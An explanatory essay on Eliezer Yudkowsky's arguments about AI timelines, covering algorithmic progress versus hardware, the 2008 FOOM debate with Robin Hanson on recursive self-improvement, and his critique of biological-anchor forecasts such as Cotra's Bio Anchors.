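# Eliezer Yudkowsky on algorithms, hardware and the timing of advanced AI

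## Yudkowsky's claim: the more builders know, the less hardware AGI needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He has argued for decades with people who forecast when such AI will arrive. Many of them estimate how much computing power an artificial mind needs, often by comparison with the human brain, and then extend the trend in computer power until it reaches that amount. Yudkowsky objects that the amount isn't fixed, because it depends on how well the builders understand what they are doing, and their understanding changes.

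An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a computer. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to them until the network does well on a great many examples. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on two numbers, and speed in FLOP per second. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks.

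### Three factors and two lines

Yudkowsky set out his model in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he argues with invented versions of earlier forecasters, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec. The arrival of AGI, he writes, depends on three things:

1. the computing power available, which rises steadily and is easy to graph;
2. knowledge of cognition and algorithms, which also grows but is much harder to graph;
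3. the computing power that AGI requires at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

AGI becomes possible in the first year when the available hardware meets or exceeds what builders need, given what they know by then. Yudkowsky expects that requirement to fall over time because civilisations seldom lose technical knowledge. Available hardware is rising, so it must eventually reach the falling requirement. He can therefore predict AGI at some point but not when, because he can chart only one of the two trends.

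An example with invented numbers shows how much a falling compute requirement could matter. Suppose developers can put 10^24 FLOP into a training run today, and AGI would take 10^30 FLOP with today's knowledge. If the first figure rises tenfold every three years and the second falls tenfold, the gap of six powers of ten closes in nine years, instead of the eighteen it would take if the requirement stayed fixed.

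| Invented case | Gap today | Lines meet after |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement is 10^30 FLOP | 10^6 | 9 years |
| Requirement is really 10^27 FLOP | 10^3 | 4.5 years |
| Requirement is really 10^36 FLOP | 10^12 | 18 years |
| Requirement is 10^30, but an early insight cuts it a thousandfold | 10^3 | 4.5 years |

A forecaster with a perfect graph of hardware could not tell which of these rows is right. The timing of an insight matters too. If the thousandfold reduction came in year six, when the gap had shrunk to a factor of 100, the lines would cross at once, with no warning for anyone watching the hardware graph. The example also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because it assumes that the requirement falls at a steady, known rate. Yudkowsky thinks we know neither the rate nor the level of the requirement.

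Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He calls this Moore's Law of Mad Science, after the regular growth in the power of computer chips. Even if that were exactly true, he says, no one could use it to predict a date without also knowing the minimum IQ today.

Yudkowsky dismisses the idea of graphing knowledge by counting published papers as silly and easy to game. Much earlier, he opened the August 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, later a chapter in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008), by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". If he is right, asking researchers how far along they are will not reliably measure knowledge either.

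The model treats the two lines as if they moved independently, a weakness that is not apparent in the worked example. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, commented under the essay that more compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worth developing algorithms that work well only at large scale. Hardware growth would then push the required line down as well as the available line up, and a hardware graph would carry more information about the date than Yudkowsky allows. Shulman added that compute had grown by many powers of ten and human research labour by only a few, so compute deserved most of a forecaster's attention. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that this does not follow, because labour sets the speed at which algorithms improve. Kosoy argued that even a workforce of constant size keeps adding new algorithms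 every year, and that forecasters need to know how much of this progress has accumulated.

### Why a mind might need less computation than a brain

Yudkowsky is much more confident about how little hardware AGI could need than about how much it needs now. He predicts that builders who really knew what they were doing could make a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer FLOP per second than the brain uses. He has three reasons for this prediction.

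One is serial speed. A typical neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second at most, while a chip can carry out around a billion sequential steps a second. The brain compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A fast serial machine can imitate a thousand slow parallel ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse is not generally possible, because a step may need the result of the one before it. Yudkowsky imagines having to write a spreadsheet program for a computer that runs at 100 steps a second. It might take a billion processors, most of them looking up stored results, because of the slow clock and not because spreadsheets inherently need that much hardware. The example shows that some tasks need less hardware when it is fast and serial, but not how much of general intelligence consists of such tasks.

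The second ground is a similar asymmetry. Precise components can imitate noisy ones with little hardware, but the reverse takes a lot. For example, neurons could be wired up to add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but they would need more synapses (the junctions between neurons) than a chip needs transistors to do the same.

Yudkowsky also argues from evolution's record. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the fuel molecule of living cells, has been evolving for over 1.5 billion years and comes close to perfect thermodynamic efficiency. Neurons evolved more recently. They send a signal by letting thousands of ions through their membranes and then pumping them out again, which Yudkowsky estimates is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. The brain's "software" for general intelligence is more recent still, and he finds it very hard to believe that evolution got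 that part nearly perfect.

The half-million figure drew the sharpest technical objection. The limit behind it comes from Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that interviewed physicists on the subject, summarises as follows: erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 0.02 electronvolts. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the physics of brains and computers, argued in the comments that the brain is much closer to the practical limit than Yudkowsky supposes. Cells use roughly one ATP molecule per bit to copy DNA, which is within about a factor of ten of Landauer's minimum, and this suggested to him that evolution would have made neurons efficient too. By his estimate a synaptic operation uses some ten million times the minimum,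 but a synapse multiplies signals as well as flipping bits, and analogue multiplication at 8-bit precision takes 10,000 to 100,000 charge carriers by itself. Most of the remaining energy is used to send signals along wires, and some is used for learning and cell maintenance.

Adele Lopez replied that Cannell was missing the point because he had defended the brain's energy efficiency, when computational efficiency is what matters for AGI. Another commenter gave the example of multiplying two four-digit numbers. Each switch in a pocket calculator may use more energy than a neuron's spike, but the calculator uses less energy in total than the brain because it needs so few switches. Cannell answered, with some justification, that Yudkowsky had brought up energy in the first place.

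Both are right, I think one has to say, about different sentences in the essay.

 The energy figure is weak support for the conclusion, and the conclusion does not need it.

The figure has held up better than Cannell's first comment suggests. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the way a neuron sends one bit along its fibre to be very far from the theoretical limit, and Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) record a similar opinion from Riedel. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a later response to Cannell, goes through his numbers. Cannell allows about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit analogue multiplication, but physics does not require multiplication to be analogue, and the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is below 0.32. Moving a bit from place to place has no minimum energy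 requirement either. Cannell replied that he had meant the limits of conventional computers, which turn the energy of each erased bit into heat, and he agreed that he should say so. Yudkowsky's claim depends on software efficiency, which Cannell's own long treatment, *Brain Efficiency*, lists as a separate measure and does not directly address.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns what builders could do with enough knowledge, not how existing machines perform. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, note that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI systems use. At one extreme of knowledge, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a home computer from 1995. At the other, he puts the researchers of 1960, who knew so little that, given an unlimited computer,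 their quickest route to AGI might have been to breed programs by blind evolution, which would have taken some 10^43 operations.

### What the claim leaves to hardware

Hardware still matters in this model, because hardware and knowledge substitute for each other, and builders with enough compute can get by with less understanding. Yudkowsky thinks this has already happened. Training enormous networks uses far more compute than older methods did, he writes, but it requires programmers to know a good deal less.

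The claim is also more compatible than it may seem with the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who holds that general methods that learn from large amounts of data and computation beat programs that rely on people's own ideas about a subject. Sutton argues against building knowledge of chess or grammar into a program by hand, whereas Yudkowsky is talking about knowledge of how to build a mind, of which a better general learning method is a prime example.

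His example is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the output of 107 separate models. A programmer today would ask why the team did not train one bigger model, but nobody had yet discovered a standard way to turn much more compute into better results. Mark Xu, another commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, turned this into a general rule: each algorithm has a range within which extra compute helps, returns fall steeply beyond it, and much of the value of a new algorithm comes from widening that range. So a hardware graph can overstate progress as well as understate it, because compute that no known method can use brings AGI no closer.

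### A ceiling that has to fall

Yudkowsky has drawn a policy from the model. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he called for governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train the most powerful systems, track the chips, and cap the compute anyone may use in training. He said they should lower the cap over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries.

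With the invented numbers, a fixed ceiling would only delay AGI, which is why it would not satisfy Yudkowsky. If a law capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP, the requirement would still fall from 10^30 by a factor of ten every three years and reach the ceiling after 18 years. That is twice the wait without the law, and a single thousandfold insight would shorten it by nine years. To keep the original margin, legislators would have to lower the ceiling tenfold every three years without knowing how large the margin was, because nobody can measure the requirement.

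A ceiling on computing power that keeps falling must eventually reach machines that ordinary firms and people own. Before he wrote for TIME, Yudkowsky told the journalist John Horgan, in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could not see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He wished for a well-paid research project on an island, whose members could work on parts of the AGI problem without publishing the results. He has tried to act on the same reasoning himself. When he needed an example of an algorithm that might cut the cost of AGI for the 2021 essay, he picked one he did not expect to work, and explained that he would not have drawn attention to it otherwise.

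## AI that improves AI: the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson and the 2013 report

Until recently, people supplied all the insight that lowered the compute needed for AGI. Yudkowsky has long argued that AI will eventually supply such insight too, and that progress could then be much faster than any past trend. In late 2008 he debated this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "FOOM" was the debate's nickname for a very fast rise in the ability of an AI that improves itself.

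Hanson estimated from earlier economic transitions that the next one would make the world economy double every week to month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. But he doubted that one project could make that transition far ahead of everyone else.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky began by describing how steady effort can produce sudden jumps. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) defines a cascade as one improvement leading to another of a different kind. For example, farming made people settle, settled people traded repeatedly, and repeated trade led to records of debts, which led to writing.

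In a cycle, the output of a repeatable process feeds back in as its input. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split other atoms, and the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. Someone who had only watched the first 56 layers would have expected the 57th to make little difference.

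An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. One insight can lead to others in a cascade, but insights don't cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful.

Yudkowsky uses "recursion" to mean that improvements act on whatever is producing them. Writing and science made people far more productive but did not change the brains that invented them. He illustrated the difference with the computer mouse, which Douglas Engelbart's team introduced. An ordinary mouse helps a little with some of the work of designing the next tool. Yudkowsky wrote that if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the consequences might have been serious.

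If progress has followed some curve *y = F(t)*, where *t* is calendar time, recursion replaces this with *dy/dt = F(y)*, so the speed of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. When Hanson pointed out that factors can reinforce each other in a loop without growth accelerating, Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving AIs would not take off. He said such a process could "bottleneck for a billion years".

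Optimizing compilers, which rewrite other programs to run faster, stall in this way when run on themselves. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, which lets it find 20% more improvements in the same time. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. EURISKO, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, went further because it could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game without having played a human before, but it also ran out of useful improvements.

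### When the engineers run on their own chips

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001 about a chart of Moore's Law. The chart showed the same pace of progress from the year when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain to the year when it would match a billion. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once such minds existed. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. He also suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as their designers' abilities.

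Yudkowsky acknowledges that this was an off-the-cuff reply, but he saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. A doubling every 18 months measures how fast human engineers work through a problem of unknown difficulty, so faster engineers should work through it faster.

He illustrated this with engineers who run as software on the chips they design. If each doubling of chip speed takes them 18 months of their own time, the first takes 18 calendar months. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9, the third 4.5, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. If the engineers instead benefit from each small gain at once, without waiting for a full doubling, then *dy/dt = 2^(y/18)*, where *y* is the number of months they have experienced and *t* is the number of calendar months. In that case *y* reaches infinity after 18/ln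 2, or about 26, calendar months.

Nothing physical can do that, and Yudkowsky believed neither the numbers nor the scenario. He thought the example was useful because it shows how briefly an ordinary obstacle would delay engineers who run much faster than people. If they are already running 64 times faster when chip design gets stuck for ten years of their own time, the delay lasts less than two months on the calendar.

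The example leaves out everything in research besides thinking. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's engineers would hardly notice if they had to use ten-year-old computers, and that Moore's Law would slow from 18 months per doubling to perhaps 19. A commenter who had worked in process engineering at Intel corrected him, saying that progress there depended heavily on simulations and that the time needed to design a chip scaled closely with the available computing power. But many physical experiments on manufacturing would not go faster with better computers. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea how much the engineers depended on physics simulations. The correction implies that the feedback from chips to chip design was stronger than he had thought, but also that fast thinkers would spend more of their time waiting for results.

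### Hanson's case for many small pieces

Hanson opened the debate by imagining a company called UberTool, which plans to improve its tools with its own tools, in secret, until it can undersell most of the world's industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor. The closest real case he knew of was Engelbart, who saw as early as 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. Engelbart's team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to taking over any industry.

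Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have saved the project. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He thought AI would be similar, with accumulated content mattering more than architecture, the overall design of the system. He defended Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to give a computer a huge store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on it. If a capable mind consists mostly of content, a small team with a clever design still has nearly all the work ahead of it.

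A leader's ideas can also spread to its rivals. Hanson noted that early life seems to have wiped out every rival form, while the first farmers and the first industrial nations gained much smaller advantages over their rivals. He attributed the difference mainly to information spreading more easily, partly through shared standards. Yudkowsky replied that hominids did pull away from chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements crossed into the chimpanzee line. Whether AI projects would be more like species or like trading nations depends on how much they can copy from one another. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had made Hanson's picture more credible to him.

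Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky's method. He said he was using well-tested ideas from social science, while Yudkowsky had a new theory that nobody had tested. He argued that people should first show that new abstractions work on familiar problems, and that the distant future was "just the wrong place to try new things". He tried to test the theory himself. He thought it implied that the arrival of human culture sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, yet the three speedups were similar in size. He also objected that farming probably led to writing and not the reverse. That objection has little force against Yudkowsky's later posts, which also put farming first.

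Yudkowsky answered the complaint about method with an argument from economics. In the 1970s Robert Lucas pointed out that a well-measured relationship between inflation and unemployment had held only while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank changed its policy, people changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Past growth curves come from a world in which every researcher had a human brain, so Yudkowsky expected them to shift too. Hanson's model let people copy minds but not make them larger or better designed. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible. Yudkowsky agreed but said that all the omissions pushed the estimate towards slower growth.

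That seems right about the direction. It gives no size, however, and Yudkowsky admitted he had no numbers to set against Hanson's doubling times.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* was his attempt to state the disagreement precisely enough for someone to settle it. The key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, his term for how much further improvement an AI gains by using its own thinking to improve itself. He borrows *k* from the nuclear pile as a rough measure of this return, but warns that he is not arguing from the analogy. Three ranges of *k* lead to very different futures.

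**If *k* is below 1, the gains from self-improvement shrink toward zero.** The argument is that most search problems are exponentially large, so each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work. An AI that invests work *w* in itself gains only log(*w*). If it reinvests that gain, it reaches log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. The first reinvestment adds about 0.1%, and the next adds almost nothing.

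**If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually.** The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, AIs would join the economy as additional workers, and no single AI would matter much among billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

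**If *k* is far above 1, there is an explosion.** Yudkowsky argues that people have never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves faster neurons or better brain algorithms, but that an AI could do the equivalent, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

The speed of each reinvestment matters as well as its size. Fermi's pile, with a *k* of 1.0006, doubled its output every two minutes, and it was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer quick reinvestments, such as rewriting its code or renting existing computers, to waiting years for a new generation of chips, so his forecast of an explosion does not depend on Moore's Law continuing.

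More hardware could still trigger an intelligence explosion. More compute makes each algorithmic improvement more valuable, so the same AI design might have a *k* below 1 on a small cluster and above 1 on a large one. Better algorithms keep changing how much hardware is needed to push *k* above 1, so Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed".

### Chess programs and human ancestors

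Computer chess provides evidence for more than one of these cases. Exponentially more computing power lets a fixed program look only linearly further ahead, and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, also rises linearly, as someone who expects a fizzle would predict. But programmers also improved the programs. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion FLOP per second, with Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Deep Blue also used custom chess chips, which a count of FLOP leaves out, so the comparison probably understates how much less hardware the newer program needed. The comparison shows that human programmers got good returns from improving algorithms, but it is not yet evidence that a program could get them by working on itself.

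He puts more weight on human evolution. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each step up in intelligence needed ten times as much work as the last, the second interval should have been far longer. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so exponentially more hardware wasn't necessary either.

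One difficulty is that selection on brains may have become much stronger late in hominid evolution, once hominids were competing mainly by outwitting each other. Equal stretches of time would then involve very unequal amounts of selection. Yudkowsky grants that selection on brains probably intensified, but he argues that the mathematics of selection limits how far this can explain the record. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. A 3% advantage in a population of 500,000 needs some 875 generations. If later improvements had raised fitness only slightly, most of them would have died out.

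The formula measures reproductive success, but an AI needs better research. Yudkowsky concedes that reproductive success can be out of proportion to research ability, for instance if people preferred the wittiest available mate and small differences in intelligence therefore brought a large reproductive advantage. Humans may also have gained most of their advantage by crossing a single threshold, when they became able to pass on knowledge through language. He thinks there are more thresholds ahead, but says that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute such claims.

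Of all Yudkowsky's evidence, the record of modern science seems to me the most relevant to the dispute, and it does not favour him. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. At face value, this means that returns on research have fallen sharply. He prefers to blame bureaucracy and the difficulty of coordinating many people, which a single AI might not face, but admits that the sociology of science is not his field.

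### What the 2013 report leaves unknown

Yudkowsky hoped that others would turn each position into explicit growth curves and discard those that conflict with history. He expected this to produce a few crude yes-or-no answers, including a yes to FOOM, but not a date: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His own median estimate and Carl Shulman's were 45 years apart, a gap he thought too large to ignore.

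He also thought it unlikely that anyone could learn what an AI project would look like just before it took off, or how the value of smarter researchers compares with that of a thousand times more computing power. He was unsure how capable an AI would have to be to start the process, but guessed somewhere well above an improved compiler and well below a fast copy of the mathematician John von Neumann.

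### How the dispute has fared

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this in his favour, because a simpler architecture had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that one program for one game was weak evidence about AI as a whole. AlphaGo Zero also provides little evidence about recursive self-improvement, since people designed its learning method and the program did not redesign it.

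By 2021 Yudkowsky had admitted that he underrated how far simple architectures would generalize. This error doesn't clearly favor either side of his debate with Hanson. General ability came from simpler designs than even Yudkowsky had expected, which counts against Hanson's view of architecture. But language models acquired much of that ability from content, in the form of an enormous amount of human writing, and they did so without first rewriting themselves.

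Economists have begun to measure something close to *k*. They ask how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does the research and nothing else holds it back, progress accelerates when this value is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated a value below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI's estimates for several other kinds of software were above 1, with wide uncertainty.

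Something else may well hold it back, as the engineer from Intel had warned, because AI researchers need compute for experiments and a million tireless programmers would still have to share the available chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI companies. In one version of their model, extra research labour could readily make up for a shortage of compute. In another, where experiments had to grow along with the largest models, extra labour could not make up for the shortage at all. Their data did not settle which version is right, so they left open whether software alone could produce an explosion.

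Reports from inside the companies are also mixed. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI was already speeding up research at one lab, and moved its forecasts earlier largely for that reason.

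AI could be contributing a lot even if the rate of progress is steady, because the remaining problems may be getting harder at the same time. A better test would be to adapt Yudkowsky's question about Intel and ask how much a lab would slow down if its researchers had to go back to the tools of a few years ago.

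## The 2021 argument against forecasting AGI from brains and evolution

In 2013 Yudkowsky would not name even a decade for AGI. Other forecasters kept naming years, and many of them estimated how much compute AGI needs from a biological anchor, a quantity taken from the brain or from evolution. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that three such forecasts, from 1988, about 2006 and 2020, make the same mistake.

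### From one brain to all of evolution

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He based this on the amount of calculation done by the retina, which scientists understood better than the rest of the brain. He then extended the trend in computer power and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008, but nobody had a human-level AI to run on them.

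In the dialogue, Moravec's character forecasts "strong AI" for around 2010, but readers disagree about whether Moravec himself did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that this was probably a misreading. He quoted Moravec as writing that, if the trend held, a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec's forecast for AI itself fell between those dates, with a wide margin of error. Others found a passage about human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028, but disagreed about whether it referred to intelligent machines or only to cheap hardware. Yudkowsky treats Moravec's forecast as the first in a series of failures, but if Moravec meant 2028, it has not failed yet.

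The second forecast came from an unnamed person on the internet in about 2006, who tried to correct Moravec by counting the computation needed to design a brain as well as to run one. This person added up the computation in every brain before modern humans, got about 10^43 operations (Yudkowsky is unsure of the exact exponent), and concluded that AGI was a long way off.

### How Bio Anchors arrives at 2050

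The third is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy that people usually call Bio Anchors. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution. She began with the compute it would take using the methods of 2020. For neural networks she used the formula

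training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and she put it at about 3 × 10^14. *K* and α describe how the amount of training data needed grows with *P*.

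*H* is the horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A system that answers customers' calls might learn from a few seconds of conversation at a time, while the value of some abilities might only become clear after years. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

She then added three anchors that use biology more directly. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives these medians and weights:

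| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | The formula above, with short, medium or long horizons | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% in total |
| Genome | The same formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

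The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are much too low.

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs only about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher, partly because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, and partly because such a low requirement would imply that existing AI projects should already have come close to succeeding. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her calculation for evolution, which multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP per second to get 10^41 FLOP. That rate assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* later used animals' energy use to calculate upper limits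 of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, which are close to Cotra's figure for such a rough calculation.

To turn estimates of compute into dates, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

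A simplified calculation shows how these combine. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. If better algorithms and falling hardware prices each halve the cost every two and a half years, the run would cost about $150 billion by 2040. A developer could just afford that if spending followed the projected trend and reached about $180 billion by then. Cotra's overall result is later because she put most of the weight on larger compute requirements and limited the algorithmic gains. She found a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, and rounded the median to 2050.

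### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI needs 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky thinks that forecasts based on computation are no better. We know roughly how neurons and chips use energy, so we can see that comparing their power use doesn't help us predict AGI. We don't know how brains turn computation into thought, or how the first AGI will, and he thinks comparing computation looks more sensible only because of this ignorance.

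Holden Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy at the time, replied that he would take a forecast based on power use seriously under certain conditions. The power used for useful computing would have to be measurable separately from waste, and AI would have to improve steadily as it used more. AI's power use would also have to be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's as AI began to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition. It would help if AI had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if no better measure were available. Karnofsky thinks computation does have these properties.

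This is a good answer to the claim that such comparisons are worthless. A resource can be informative if ability has followed it closely, even when two systems use it differently. Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), tested the point with a joke about a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space, extends the trend in the size of ships, and predicts spaceships for the year when ships become as big as the moon. Making a ship bigger doesn't help it leave the Earth, but more computation can, at least in principle, make up for a lack of understanding, because someone with enough of it could rerun evolution.

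But Karnofsky's conditions don't show that using as much computation as a brain should produce as much ability. He bases that on his judgment that human scientists can use computation about as well as evolution did. When the character Moravec says something similar, Yudkowsky answers that, if so, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Cotra made a similar comparison herself, judging that DeepMind's StarCraft program used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Alexander wrote that he had no idea what that meant. Without a common test for bees and StarCraft programs, both sides are relying on intuition here.

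### The upper-bound dilemma

Yudkowsky takes his next premise from his own model, in which AGI needs less compute as knowledge grows. An estimate based on the most compute-efficient method known today should therefore be too high. He says he dismissed the figure of 10^43 in 2006 for this reason. He expected somebody to find a method that needed less compute than repeating evolution, but he had not foreseen gradient descent, the training method behind modern neural networks. By his reckoning, gradient descent cut the compute needed by ten orders of magnitude.

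A character representing Open Philanthropy points out that Bio Anchors already allows for better algorithms. Yudkowsky replies that it allows for the same approach getting faster, but he expects a paradigm shift to a different kind of method, and he doubts that a steady halving time can describe such a shift.

The character then points out that Yudkowsky also says networks like those of 2020, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated, might never reach human intelligence. In that case her estimate could be too low, and he can't call it a predictable overestimate. If they would work, her estimate is an upper limit on the compute AGI needs, which is useful to know. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that" and splits his claim in two. He now says that one can learn very little from the biological estimate about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own model leads him to think Cotra's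 dates are too late.

The second claim has done well. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Yudkowsky's argument for the claim was weaker. He imagined a scale running from the computation needed to evolve a brain down to the computation needed to run one, with AI moving towards the lower end as knowledge grows. He called this a clever argument for people who insist on using biology, and said it was not how he thought about the question. History doesn't clearly support the argument either. Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that Moravec, as Yudkowsky reads him, expected AI too early, and that the shift to deep learning made training require far more computation than Moravec had imagined.

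Karnofsky's main reply concerns the first claim. He reads Bio Anchors as a way to set limits on the date, without pinpointing it. By the time a developer can afford the brute-force method, someone may well have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper route. In symbols, if someone does pay for the run once it is affordable,

*P*(AI by year *t*) ≥ *P*(the method works) × *P*(affordable by year *t*, if it works)

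Suppose a forecaster gives the method a 70% chance of working and, if it does, a 60% chance of being affordable by 2050. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 is then at least 42%. If the method has only a 10% chance of working, the minimum falls to 6%. The dilemma is less stark than it looks in the dialogue, because an uncertain upper limit still gives some information, and how much depends on how likely the method is to work. Yudkowsky called the assumption that it would work "not only tentative but probably false", and Karnofsky thought that a slightly modified version was probably true, but neither calculated this probability.

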